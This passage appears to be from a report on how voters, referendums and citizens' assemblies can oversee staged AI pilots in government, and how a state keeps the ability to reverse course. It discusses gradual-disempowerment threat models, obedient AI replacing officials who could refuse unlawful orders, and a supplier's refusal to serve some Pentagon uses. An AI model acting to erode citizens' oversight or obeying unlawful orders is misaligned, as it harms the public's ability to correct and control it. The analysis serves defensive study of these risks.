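| Referendum | Yes or no to one text | Clearly if the text covers nothing else |
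| Citizens' assembly | Recommendations, with reasons and conditions | Very clearly, but from perhaps a hundred people |

Even after a scandal, voters may not decide an election on the system that caused it. The Australian government that ran Robodebt won the May 2019 election, more than two years after newspapers first reported the false demands. In the Netherlands, the cabinet resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The authority had used a self-learning model to help choose whom to check. Two months later, the prime minister's party came first again in an election held during the pandemic.

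A party can even win when most voters disagree with it about AI and every other issue. Suppose five people vote on three issues: AI pilots, taxes and housing. Three of them agree with the governing party on two issues each, but each disagrees with it on a different one. The other two disagree with it on everything. The party wins by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five disagree with it. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. A government that wins such an election has no mandate for its AI pilots in particular.

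### Two fears about voting for a trial

Voters can reject a worthwhile trial even when the trial is the only thing they are voting on. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) explains why with a model of a group that votes repeatedly on a reform without knowing in advance who will benefit. Each voter fears losing from the reform while the winners have enough votes to keep it forever, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Voters also fear gaining from the reform and then seeing everyone else vote it down, which he calls winner frustration.

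Suppose three voters each have a 50% chance of gaining 1 from a reform and a 50% chance of losing 1. A free trial reveals who gains. A voter who alone decided whether to keep the reform would keep it after learning that they gain and drop it after learning that they lose, so the trial would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to them.

Under majority rule, the reform continues if at least two of the three gain. The chance that a given voter gains and at least one of the others does too is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The chance that the voter loses and the other two outvote them is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The trial is therefore worth 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25 to each voter, half as much as before.

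Changing the number of votes needed to keep the reform reduces one fear and increases the other:

| Votes needed to keep the reform | Cost of the loser trap | Cost of winner frustration | Value of the trial to each voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Two | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The value also falls as the electorate grows, because each person has less control over what happens next. With 101 voters and majority rule it is about 0.04, and with a million it is about 0.0004. If the inconvenience of the trial were 0.1 per person, an electorate of three would accept the trial and one of 101 would refuse it.

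Part of this loss is unavoidable, because one decision binds everybody and they can't all get their way. With these figures, majority rule gives the group the best possible total. A group can do worse than it needs to when people learn at different times, as in Strulovici's full model.

In that model, an odd number of voters continually choose by majority between the status quo and the reform. The status quo gives everyone a benefit of *s* a year. The reform gives each winner an average of *g* a year, which is more than *s*, and each loser nothing. A winner's benefits arrive at random times, on average *λ* times a year, and the first one proves that the voter is a winner. While voters wait for a first benefit, the probability *p* they assign to being winners falls at the rate *λp*(1 − *p*).

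A voter who decided alone would continue until *p* fell to

*μs*/(*μg* + *g* − *s*),

where *μ* is the rate at which the voter discounts the future, divided by *λ*. A voter who saw no value in learning would stop earlier, when *p* fell to *s*/*g*. With *s* = 1, *g* = 10 and *μ* = 0.1, these limits are 1% and 10%. A majority of unsure voters stops somewhere between the two, and the larger the electorate, the closer its limit eventually comes to 10%. A very large electorate therefore votes almost as if the trial had nothing to teach it.

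When one voter learns that they gain from the reform, the others become more willing to continue it, because they hope to gain too and would then need allies to keep it. The exception is when this voter gives those who gain a majority. The reform then becomes permanent, and everyone who is still waiting to learn whether they gain is immediately worse off.

The majority gives up on a reform earlier than a planner who counts everyone's benefit equally would, because its members have only partial control over later decisions and ignore the gains of people who already know they are winners. No fixed voting threshold reliably solves this, so Strulovici proposes a threshold that rises over time on a schedule agreed at the start. If the reform is good for society, the number of proven winners should grow, so the reform should be able to pass a higher threshold at each vote. A parliament could require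 the support of a third of its members to start a pilot, half to extend it and 60% to make the system permanent.

In the model, people vote only for their own benefit, but many real voters would object to an AI system that harmed their neighbours. The main version also includes only good news. When Strulovici adds sudden bad news, a group may end a trial too late as well as too early, and it may even reject a reform that is better on average than the status quo.

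### A laboratory test

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested a simpler version with 96 students, who played 15 rounds in groups of three that changed each round. A safe project paid everyone 350 tokens. A risky one paid 500 to players of a "high" type and 50 to the rest, and each player had a 50% chance of being high. If a group began the risky project, each high player had a 50% chance of learning their type. If the group continued the project, high players had a second chance to learn it before the group made its final choice.

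Half the students voted by majority at every stage. The other half voted only at the start and the end, which in theory was the best rule for these payoffs.

The difference should matter most when exactly one player gets good news in the first stage. Each of the other two then has a one in three chance of being high, and so a one in six chance of good news in the next stage. Good news would earn that player 150 tokens more than the safe project, an average gain of 25. But there is also a 5/36 chance that only the other unsure player gets good news. The two winners would then impose the risky project on a player who expects to lose 210 tokens from it, an average loss of about 29. Each unsure player should therefore vote to stop, which saves that player about 4 tokens on average but costs the known winner about 46.

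In practice the groups stopped in only 33% of these cases, because 55% of the players without good news voted to continue. Freer and colleagues call this overoptimism. It partly solved the problem that the theoretical rule was meant to address, but it also led some groups to adopt projects at the end that they should have dropped.

| Players with good news by the end | Best choice | Adopted when voting at every stage | Adopted with no middle vote |
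|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drop | 8% | 12% |
| One | Drop | 22% | 36% |
| Two or three | Adopt | 75% | 94% |

Voting at every stage was better at stopping bad projects than the theoretical rule, which left out the middle vote. This outweighed the theoretical rule's advantage in keeping good projects. Groups that voted at every stage lost an average of 3.03 tokens compared with always choosing the safe project, while groups without the middle vote lost 14.43. In the last five rounds, groups that voted at every stage made a small profit of 7.9 tokens, while those without the middle vote still lost 0.8.

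The gap between the two rules over the whole experiment was less than 60 US cents, and students in groups of three may behave differently from parties in a parliament. Still, the experiment is a reason to keep a vote between the stages of a pilot, as the housing committee does, especially if the pilot's supporters tend to be too hopeful. A parliament can reduce the two fears in other ways. Guaranteeing a human alternative makes losing less harmful, and guaranteeing the pilot a minimum running time unless it does harm protects people who would benefit from it.

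### Candidates who hand decisions to an AI

Some candidates have promised to let an AI make or direct their decisions, and others have promised to use AI to find out what people want.

Victor Miller, a librarian, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 as the self-described "meat avatar" of a chatbot named VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen). Miller would attend ceremonies while the bot made the political decisions and signed or vetoed legislation, according to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*. Officials explained in Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) that only a qualified elector can run in Wyoming and that VIC was not a registered voter. The ballot therefore carried only Miller's name.

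Miller received 327 of the 11,036 votes (3%) in the August primary and came fourth of six, according to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*. Only the top two advanced. Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball* reports that OpenAI had shut down Miller's account during the campaign. If a mayor's decisions depend on an account that a company can close, the company can disable an official whom voters elected.

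Steve Endacott stood as "AI Steve" in the British constituency of Brighton Pavilion in July 2024. He was also the chair of Neural Voice, the company whose technology powered AI Steve, according to Euronews' *Meet AI Steve* (2024). The AI would talk with residents and collect their opinions. Endacott would then attend Parliament and follow that feedback when voting, according to his candidate statement on Democracy Club's *AI Steve*. The Electoral Commission told Rappler that Endacott, not an AI version of him, would be the member of parliament if AI Steve won. Endacott, listed as "AI, Steve", came last of eight candidates with 179 votes, or 0.3%, behind the Monster Raving Loony Party with 257, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*.

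Denmark's Synthetic Party was founded in May 2022 by an art collective and a technology foundation, and its public face was a chatbot called Leader Lars. Its makers trained the chatbot on the politics of Danish fringe parties since 1970 and hoped it would represent the 20% of Danes who do not vote, according to Mezha's *The Danish political party named Synthetic Party is led by artificial intelligence* (2022). This is a doubtful way to find out what non-voters want, since they did not vote for the fringe parties either. The party did not get onto the ballot in the 2022 election, and Leader Lars would not have been on it even if the party had qualified. A new Danish party needs about 20,000 signatures to stand, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Veganerpartiet gets green light to run in next general election* (2020).

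### Japan's Team Mirai

Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, has had much more success with the other approach. Anno came fifth of 56 candidates in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, with about 2% of the vote. An AI avatar had answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream, according to Schneier on Security's *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide*. Anno won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in 2025 as leader of a new party, Team Mirai ("Team Future").

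In Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026, Team Mirai hoped for five seats and won 11, with over 3.8 million votes on its proportional lists, according to the encyclopedia article *Team Mirai*. It won no single-member constituencies, as Adnkronos' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) shows. Its 11 seats make up 6% of the proportional seats and 2% of the whole chamber. Two of them would have gone to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), but the LDP had too few eligible candidates on its lists to fill them, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties*. Without those two, Team Mirai would have won nine seats, still four more than it had hoped for.

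| Candidate or party | What the AI would do | Who could hold the office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC, Cheyenne, 2024 | Make the mayor's decisions | Victor Miller | 3.0%, fourth of six |
| AI Steve, Brighton, 2024 | Collect opinions that would direct an MP's votes | Steve Endacott | 0.3%, last of eight |
| Synthetic Party, Denmark, 2022 | Lead the party and supply its programme | Human candidates | Not on the ballot |
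| Team Mirai, Japan, 2026 | Answer questions and organise public opinion for politicians | Human candidates | 11 of 465 seats |

Team Mirai uses part of its public funding to build an app called Mirai Assembly, where people can ask about bills and give their opinions. AI organises the responses, and the party promises that its members will base their committee questions on these responses. Members remain responsible for their votes. AI Steve's promise was similar, but Endacott offered to follow the feedback when voting.

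Survey evidence suggests that voters like consultation and dislike delegation, but these elections add little to that evidence. Miller and Endacott were almost unknown and each ran for a single post, while Team Mirai competed partly under proportional representation, where 6% support can win seats. A party with 6% in every British constituency would probably win none. Electoral rules therefore affect whether a minority with strong views about AI is represented in parliament.

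Team Mirai's voters may also have had other reasons for their choice. The Blavatnik School of Government's *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics* describes the election as effectively a vote of confidence in the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Two months earlier, Team Mirai had backed the government's supplementary budget after agreeing with the LDP on digital policy. Some people may therefore have voted for it because it was a small party that bargains with the government.

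The party's next test is whether public opinion changes what it does. *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, 조's (2026) interview with Anno for HuffPost Korea, presents the party as using AI to reflect citizens' views in real time. Voters could check this if the party published the opinions it received on each bill, the questions its members then asked, and the cases where it decided not to follow the majority. The app's users are probably younger and keener on technology than most Japanese voters, so the party will have good reasons to depart from their views, and if it never does, it is leaving part of its judgement to them.

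### Referendums on public use of algorithms

In principle, a referendum lets voters decide on AI separately from other political issues. The closest cases so far are mostly American and concern older algorithms and surveillance tools more than language models.

In November 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have upheld a state law replacing cash bail with risk assessments. Courts would have used statistical tools to help judge whether an accused person was likely to miss a hearing or commit another crime. About 56% voted against it, and the law never took effect. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, and civil rights groups that feared biased algorithms had both campaigned against the measure. A person who voted no might have objected to the tools, wanted to keep cash bail, or both. Many counties already used such tools, and the result did not require them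 to stop.

Voters in Portland, Maine, decided a narrower question on the same day, approving a ban on city officials' use of facial recognition, with penalties for violations. The city council had already passed a weaker ban that August. The vote gave the council a clear instruction about one use of AI, but city rules prevented the council from amending a voter-initiated law for five years. That is a long time to lock in a policy on a changing technology, even a ban. A referendum on AI could include a date for a second vote, or let the legislature make changes that keep to a stated purpose.

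In March 2024, about 54% of San Francisco's voters supported Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy on it to the city's elected supervisors. In effect, the voters authorised trials without knowing which technologies the police would test. The measure also relaxed rules on car chases and cut police paperwork, so the result is hard to read as a judgement on surveillance.

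Switzerland's two referendums on electronic identity cards show how repeated votes can improve a design, although they did not involve AI. In March 2021, 64% of voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued the cards. The government redesigned the scheme so that the state would issue them, and 50.4% of voters accepted it in September 2025. The first result could guide the redesign because the campaign had centred on one objection, the role of private companies.

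A parliament that wants a similarly useful answer about AI should ask voters about one use at one level of authority. A question such as "May the housing office let AI rank repair requests, if an official makes each final decision?" makes clear what voters would be accepting, whereas "Should the housing office use AI?" could mean anything from spelling checks to evictions. The vote is also more informative after a pilot, because the ballot booklet can then include the error rates and the evaluator's doubts.

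### Landemore's plan for assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly can attach conditions to its approval, whereas a referendum produces only a yes or a no. Its members can hear from the evaluator and the critics, then decide, for example, that a tool may summarise comments only if staff read everything from certain groups. A legislature can ask the assembly for advice or let it set binding terms for the next stage.

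Hélène Landemore, who helped to oversee France's convention on the end of life, has proposed assemblies on a much larger scale. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, sets out a 2026 plan for a "global constitution" for AI, written in three tiers:

1. AI companies ask their users what they want from the technology, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Language models turn the answers into a draft within months, showing where regions disagree.
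2. People from around the world discuss and correct the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, online and in person, combined with referendums where possible. A final global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the earlier text.

The companies come first because of their reach. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and Landemore argues that no government can consult so many people so quickly. The slower tiers would follow as time allowed. Landemore expects the result to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces directly but which governments lose reputation for ignoring.

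Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because its participants might not represent humanity. A large number of responses would not fix this. Suppose half the world's adults use chatbots, and 70% of users but 30% of non-users want AI in public services. A consultation of users would show 70% support, whether a thousand or a billion people answered, but support among all adults would be 50%.

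In reply, Landemore points out that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions away. The comparison supports starting with an imperfect text, but the correction took many countries more than a century, and women had to win it from the people whom the original rules had put in charge. An AI constitution would need a fixed date by which the global assembly could replace the first draft, because a replacement left to happen "as time allows" might never happen.

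Citizens' assemblies, the third tier, have a weaker claim to a mandate than an elected parliament because their members are chosen by lot and cannot be voted out. One answer is to put their proposals to a referendum, as Ireland did in 2018, when 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban on abortion after an assembly had recommended change. An assembly's support does not replace a public vote, however. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care, with 68% and 74% voting against. These had also begun with an assembly's recommendations, though the government had written its own wording.

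Capture is the more serious problem for the first tier. The companies that the constitution should restrain would host the consultation, and their models would summarise it. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of their disagreements, but Landemore notes that a handful of companies would still control them all. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and keep the companies from controlling the process.

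Without such a guarantee, AI companies have been free to consult the public once and then stop. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model gave less biased answers in some areas. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written with help from outside experts and Claude itself. OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of consulting the public, but Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

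A public body could make the plan safer by writing the questions, drawing a random sample that includes people who don't use AI, and keeping the original answers for outside researchers. The companies would then supply only translation and software. This would be slower than Landemore wants, but much faster than holding assemblies in every country.

A single parliament could use the idea on a smaller scale by asking 100 residents to set the conditions for a pilot, then calling the same people back to examine the results. The parliament would promise to follow their conditions or vote publicly on each departure. To reduce the risk of capture, neither the supplier nor the department that wants the tool should choose the experts who address the assembly.

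### When the election comes at the wrong time

Election dates are set independently of trials. If pilots start at random times in a four-year term and take 18 months to report, 37.5% of them (18/48) will be unfinished at the next election, and voters will have to judge these on promises instead of results. When a pilot does report in time, voters may have to wait up to two and a half years for the election, and the supplier may replace the model several times during that wait.

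The Swiss parliament's Pia pilot should end shortly before the federal election of October 2027, so voters are unlikely to have a full evaluation before they choose the members who will decide on Pia's future. In Japan, the voters who gave Team Mirai its 11 seats may not vote in another national election until the upper house election in 2028.

A government can also exploit the timing by announcing before an election how many hours the system has saved and waiting until afterwards to announce its errors. A parliament can make this harder by fixing the publication dates when it authorises the trial. It can require an interim report at least two months before any scheduled election, and a new vote on continuing the pilot within six months after it. The vote makes newly elected members responsible for a system they might otherwise treat as their predecessors' responsibility. Referendums and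 assemblies are easier to schedule around a trial, which is one reason to use them for decisions about particular systems and leave the broader direction to general elections.

### Advice from the systems on trial

All these routes rely on voters forming their opinions independently of the AI systems they are judging. But voters may increasingly ask a chatbot which party to support, or whether an AI trial worked.

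Andrew Hall's lab found that AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters in Japan. According to Free Systems, this was probably because the models could read a lot of material from the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. A party may therefore gain an advantage simply by publishing a lot of machine-readable text, without anyone designing the models to favour it, while newspapers that block AI companies from their articles lose influence over the answers.

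This did not obviously help the party, which fell from eight seats to four in the February 2026 election, though it might have done worse without the recommendations. Even a small effect can decide a close race. If 20% of voters ask an AI for advice and it moves 5% of them from one of the two leading parties to the other, the first loses one point of the vote and the second gains one, which reverses the result if the first was ahead by less than two points. Newspapers influence voters too, but they often disagree with one another, whereas a fault in one popular model pushes all its users in the same direction.

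The danger for staged deployment is a loop in which a model gives voters a rosy account of an AI pilot, they re-elect the government that wants to expand it, and the expansion makes more people depend on the model. Hall's finding does not show that models favour parties friendly to AI companies, but this possibility would be worth testing directly. Before an election, researchers could ask each major model hundreds of questions about the parties' AI policies, varying the voter's stated views and the order of the parties, and compare the answers with the published programmes. They should also ask about parties that want to regulate the company behind the model.

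Since 2002 Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has run Wahl-o-Mat, a voting guide that relies on the parties' own answers rather than a model's reading of the internet. A team of 24 young voters works with experts to prepare about 80 questions, the parties answer them, and the agency publishes 38 in a quiz that matches users with parties. Other organisations offer more conversational AI versions, and more than 150,000 people used one, Wahl.chat, in its first four months. Schneier on Security reports that researchers who studied such tools before the 2025 federal election found serious problems with bias and invented information. The researchers recommended testing the tools as rigorously as the official guide.

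An official guide of this kind could also make a general election more informative about AI. If one of the 38 questions asked whether an AI system may decide benefit claims when an official can overrule it, every party would have to commit to an answer before the vote. The parties would supply the answers themselves, so a chatbot's mistakes about their programmes would be easier to spot.

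## Keeping the ability to reverse course

A newly elected government can change direction on AI only if it can still run the state without the systems it inherited. Staged deployment may not preserve that ability, because every step can pass its own test while the steps together move power away from citizens. A parliament might let AI summarise public comments, then draft amendments, answer letters and choose which complaints reach a committee. Each tool may do better than the staff who used to do the work. But a resident who objects to a decision may find that one AI system reads the letter and passes a summary to another, and that no official understands the matter well enough to overrule either system.

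### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think institutions have served people fairly well because they need people in order to function, and that AI could end this need. For the state, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the offices and defend the country.
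2. This need gives citizens leverage beyond their votes, since they can strike, refuse orders or emigrate.
3. As AI becomes cheaper and more capable, governments use it to replace officials and soldiers, partly for fear of falling behind governments that already have.
4. A growing share of tax comes from the owners of AI and a shrinking share from wages, so governments depend less on the public's cooperation.
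5. Elections continue, but AI systems write and apply laws that few people can follow, and politicians lose less by ignoring voters.
6. By the time citizens want to undo the earlier steps, they no longer have the leverage to do it.

This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. Changes outside government can also speed it up, for example if companies that profit from AI lobby for wider use of AI.

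Oil states offer a partial test of the fourth step. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the text that AI systems process, compares a state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments live largely on oil income. It claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, but a government with oil money can still buy support without giving people a say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built early may survive a change in the source of a government's income. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and AI might remove that need.

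In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people organise, and technological change has often provoked conflicts that altered its course. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it is less reassuring about the later steps, when strikes would lose their force because nobody would need the strikers' labour.

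*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That assumes voting will remain as influential as it is now, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute. They expect voting to continue but to matter less.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, gives a more detailed reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which Davidson describes as rough notes. Davidson argues that people will own the AI systems, so it is more likely that a few people will gain power while most lose it. Handing decisions to AI that reliably serves people's interests could also be an improvement, because human decision-makers can be selfish and incompetent. A gradual problem also leaves time to understand it and respond.

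That last reply is close to the case for staging, and it holds only while the people losing influence can still force a response. The claim that owners will stay in control is also open to doubt. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over it. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were hardly gradual or unnoticed.

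People who work on these problems are not very hopeful. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes a July workshop in Seoul where David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the chance that things go well at about one in five. In a poll of 57 participants, the most widely shared view was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. These are guesses, though some come from people who build such tools.

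### Officials who never refuse

Davidson worries more about a leader who uses AI to avoid needing other people's consent. In an interview quoted in Gultasli's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy*, Davidson explains that leaders now depend on hundreds or thousands of people to carry out their orders. Officials who doubt that an order is legal can question it, delay it or refuse. If developers built AI to obey completely, a head of government could replace much of the civil service with systems that never object.

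If an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Replacing 18 of them with obedient AI lowers that chance to 19%. Real officials influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the loss of this safeguard is large even if the AI does all 18 jobs accurately.

An ordinary pilot would not reveal this loss, because it tests how well a system follows instructions. An evaluator could also give the system unlawful orders, such as to delay complaints from opposition districts, and record what it does. Davidson thinks AI that replaces officials must not obey every order. Somebody then has to decide which orders it refuses. If the supplier decides, a company can block an elected government, and if the government does, it can remove the refusals it finds inconvenient.

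### Ten small losses

A simple calculation shows how steps that look harmless can add up. If each of ten successive delegations leaves people able to change 95% of what they could change before, the share left at the end is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A parliament that asked of each step only whether people kept at least 90% of their influence would approve all ten.

The figure assumes that each delegation removes the same proportion of the remaining influence and that people never regain any. If each one instead removed a different 5% of the original influence, half would remain. If all ten affected the same 5%, people would keep 95%. If each delegation removed 5% of the remaining influence but people recovered half of each loss before the next one, they would end with about 78%.

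The average also doesn't show who loses the most influence. If four fifths of the population keep 70% of their influence and the rest keep 20%, the average is still 60%. People who can hire a lawyer will probably manage to reach a human official, while people who struggle with forms may not. Some decisions also matter far more than others, so losing influence over the wording of a thousand routine letters may matter less than losing the power to end one contract.

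*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1 but notes that the score does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. It also distinguishes low influence from permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic way to regain what they lost. Citizens who keep 60% of their former influence and can realistically regain the rest are arguably safer than citizens who keep 80% but cannot regain what they lost.

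### When US agencies had to give up Claude

In 2026, the US government unintentionally tested its ability to leave an AI supplier. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, had announced a deal to give all three branches of government Anthropic's Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). The health department gave Claude to all its staff that December, a couple of months after introducing ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*.

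On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that Anthropic had wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* reports that officials argued the government cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to refuse. Both sides had a point. A company should not set defence policy, but Anthropic's refusal worked a little like the refusals by officials that Davidson wants to keep possible.

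Within days, the Treasury, NASA and two other agencies told FedScoop that they had stopped using Anthropic's tools or planned to. The switch had drawbacks, though. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, which The Decoder calls outdated. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS that the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts" to train reviewers.

Replacing the model itself was the easy part of removing Claude from the Pentagon. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff had to disconnect each tool built around Claude separately, and that any replacement needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, expected a period of extra risk because people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

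A federal court paused the order on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing lists (GSA, 2026). The Pentagon still considered the company a supply-chain risk in September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

By October the health department's $1 deal was about to end. The department planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition and hold a broader competition later, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the purpose was to keep Claude running for the department's staff. The General Services Administration then negotiated a 40% discount on charges based on use, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting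 steep discounts* (2026). For a hypothetical agency whose 10,000 employees each use $20 of Claude a month at list price, the discounted bill would be $1.44 million a year.

The department may have signed a contract without competition to avoid an interruption because it found Claude more useful than ChatGPT, or because leaving had become difficult. The agencies that did leave Anthropic seem to have used Claude mostly for coding and documents, where other suppliers could take over. They showed that a government can change suppliers, which is easier than going back to working without AI.

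### Five signs that leaving is getting harder

An institution is locked in when a system has become too difficult or expensive to stop using, regardless of how well it works. The causes of lock-in develop separately, so each needs its own warning sign.

| Cause | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Staff lose the skill | Nobody in the office has done the task unaided in the past year |
| One supplier holds the data | The office cannot export its records, instructions and corrections in a form that another tool can read |
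| The contract has no exit terms | It sets no notice period and no price for help with leaving |
| The supplier controls the model | Answers change, or a version disappears, on the supplier's timetable |
| The workload assumes the tool | Doing the work by hand would take more hours than the remaining staff have |

Some evidence suggests that skills can fade within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of parliamentary clerks.

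A committee can check whether it has enough staff to go back to working without AI. If 4,000 comments take six minutes each to read, handling them by hand takes 400 hours. Three employees with 140 hours each before the deadline could do it, but one could cover only 35% of the comments. Governments may make themselves dependent on AI on purpose. Nextgov/FCW reported in August 2025 that the Trump administration hoped AI could make up for staff it had lost. A department that has already cut the jobs can't easily treat its use of AI as a trial.

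### What it costs to keep a way out

To maintain staff skills, an institution can handle some cases without AI. Suppose reviewing the comments on a bill takes 400 staff hours by hand and 100 with AI. If staff do every tenth bill by hand, the average rises to 130 hours, so the institution gives up a tenth of the time it would have saved. It also gets human work to compare with the AI's. Switching the tool off for a day without warning tests whether other software has come to depend on it. Residents may wait longer that day, so urgent cases should be exempt.

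Besides notice of model changes, exit terms should cover data export in an open format and a fixed price for help with moving to another system. Suppliers will probably charge more for this, and a small parliament may have little bargaining power. A central purchasing body can help by putting the terms in every contract. The US government has shown it can change its standard terms quickly. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies could use the GSA's new AI purchasing terms immediately, before formal rulemaking.

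A second supplier protects an institution only if staff have tested it on the same work. The health department already had ChatGPT but still wanted an urgent contract for Claude. Keeping a second supplier ready means paying for two evaluations and training staff on a tool they seldom use. Having an alternative also does not address lost skills, since staff who have forgotten how to summarise comments will depend on AI whichever company provides it.

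A public register of delegated tasks costs less. After Trump's order, FedScoop used federal AI inventories to report that the Commerce Department used Claude for analytical reports and that the Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) found a listing for a pilot at the Office of Personnel Management. A more useful register would also show each system's level of authority, who can switch it off, and when staff last did the task without it. It would take staff time and go out of date, and some entries may help attackers, so an outside auditor should check a sample each year.

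Leaving a software supplier can pay for itself. In 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source programs. It expected to save about €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million. But email is a simpler case than AI, because the office does the same work before and after the move.

### Would publicly owned AI help?

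Schneier and Sanders want governments to develop AI as an alternative to corporate systems, and they argue that democracies should not use secret, proprietary technology to make civic decisions. They expect public models to exist alongside private ones and set a standard of openness that companies would have to match. They accept that a public model could be nationalistic and that many people would not trust their own government to build one.

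Davidson doubts that every European country could build a leading model. The returns to computing power grow with scale, so small national projects would produce much weaker systems that no government would want to rely on for its security. Davidson would prefer that European countries bargain for shared access to American systems, using assets such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips.

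This disagreement is partly about different uses of AI. A country may need the strongest available model to defend itself against an enemy that has one. A committee that summarises housing comments needs only a model that meets its requirements, even if a better one exists. The committee could use a downloaded model, as the Swiss parliament does with Pia. No supplier could withdraw it, and it would cost much less than training its own.

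Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, warns that each of these arrangements moves the risk of capture somewhere else. An open model leaves control with whoever owns the computers that run it. A public computing centre that offers only closed models makes its managers the new gatekeepers. A national AI programme may end up serving a few favoured companies. Lovén also thinks a partial solution can be worse than none, because powerful actors exploit what is missing. This is an opinion article without measurements, but it sensibly advises states that pay for public computing to require open models in the same law.

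Public ownership also does little about Davidson's other worry, because a president who can order every agency to drop a company's model could order changes to a state-owned one. Parliament could put the model under an independent body, as many countries do with public broadcasters, and give the opposition and the courts access to the same version. This would slow updates, including useful ones.

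### Reviewing all the delegations together

The decision to expand a trial depends on that trial's results, so someone else has to assess the trials' combined effects. Once each parliamentary term, an audit office could examine how all the systems in the register work together. If the same model summarises comments, drafts amendments and ranks complaints, one fault could disadvantage the same group three times, while each separate evaluation finds only a small error.

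The auditors could also choose 50 decisions that residents might want to change, from a refused permit to a clause in a bill, and try to get a person with the necessary authority to reconsider each one. If they succeed in 45 cases in one term and 30 in the next, something has gone wrong, even if every system has passed its own tests. They should report the results separately for people with little money or who use a second language.

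Lovén suggests watching how many people choose a human-only service when an institution offers one. A rising number would be a sign that the institution has delegated more than its public will accept. A low number is harder to interpret, because the human service may be slow or hard to find.

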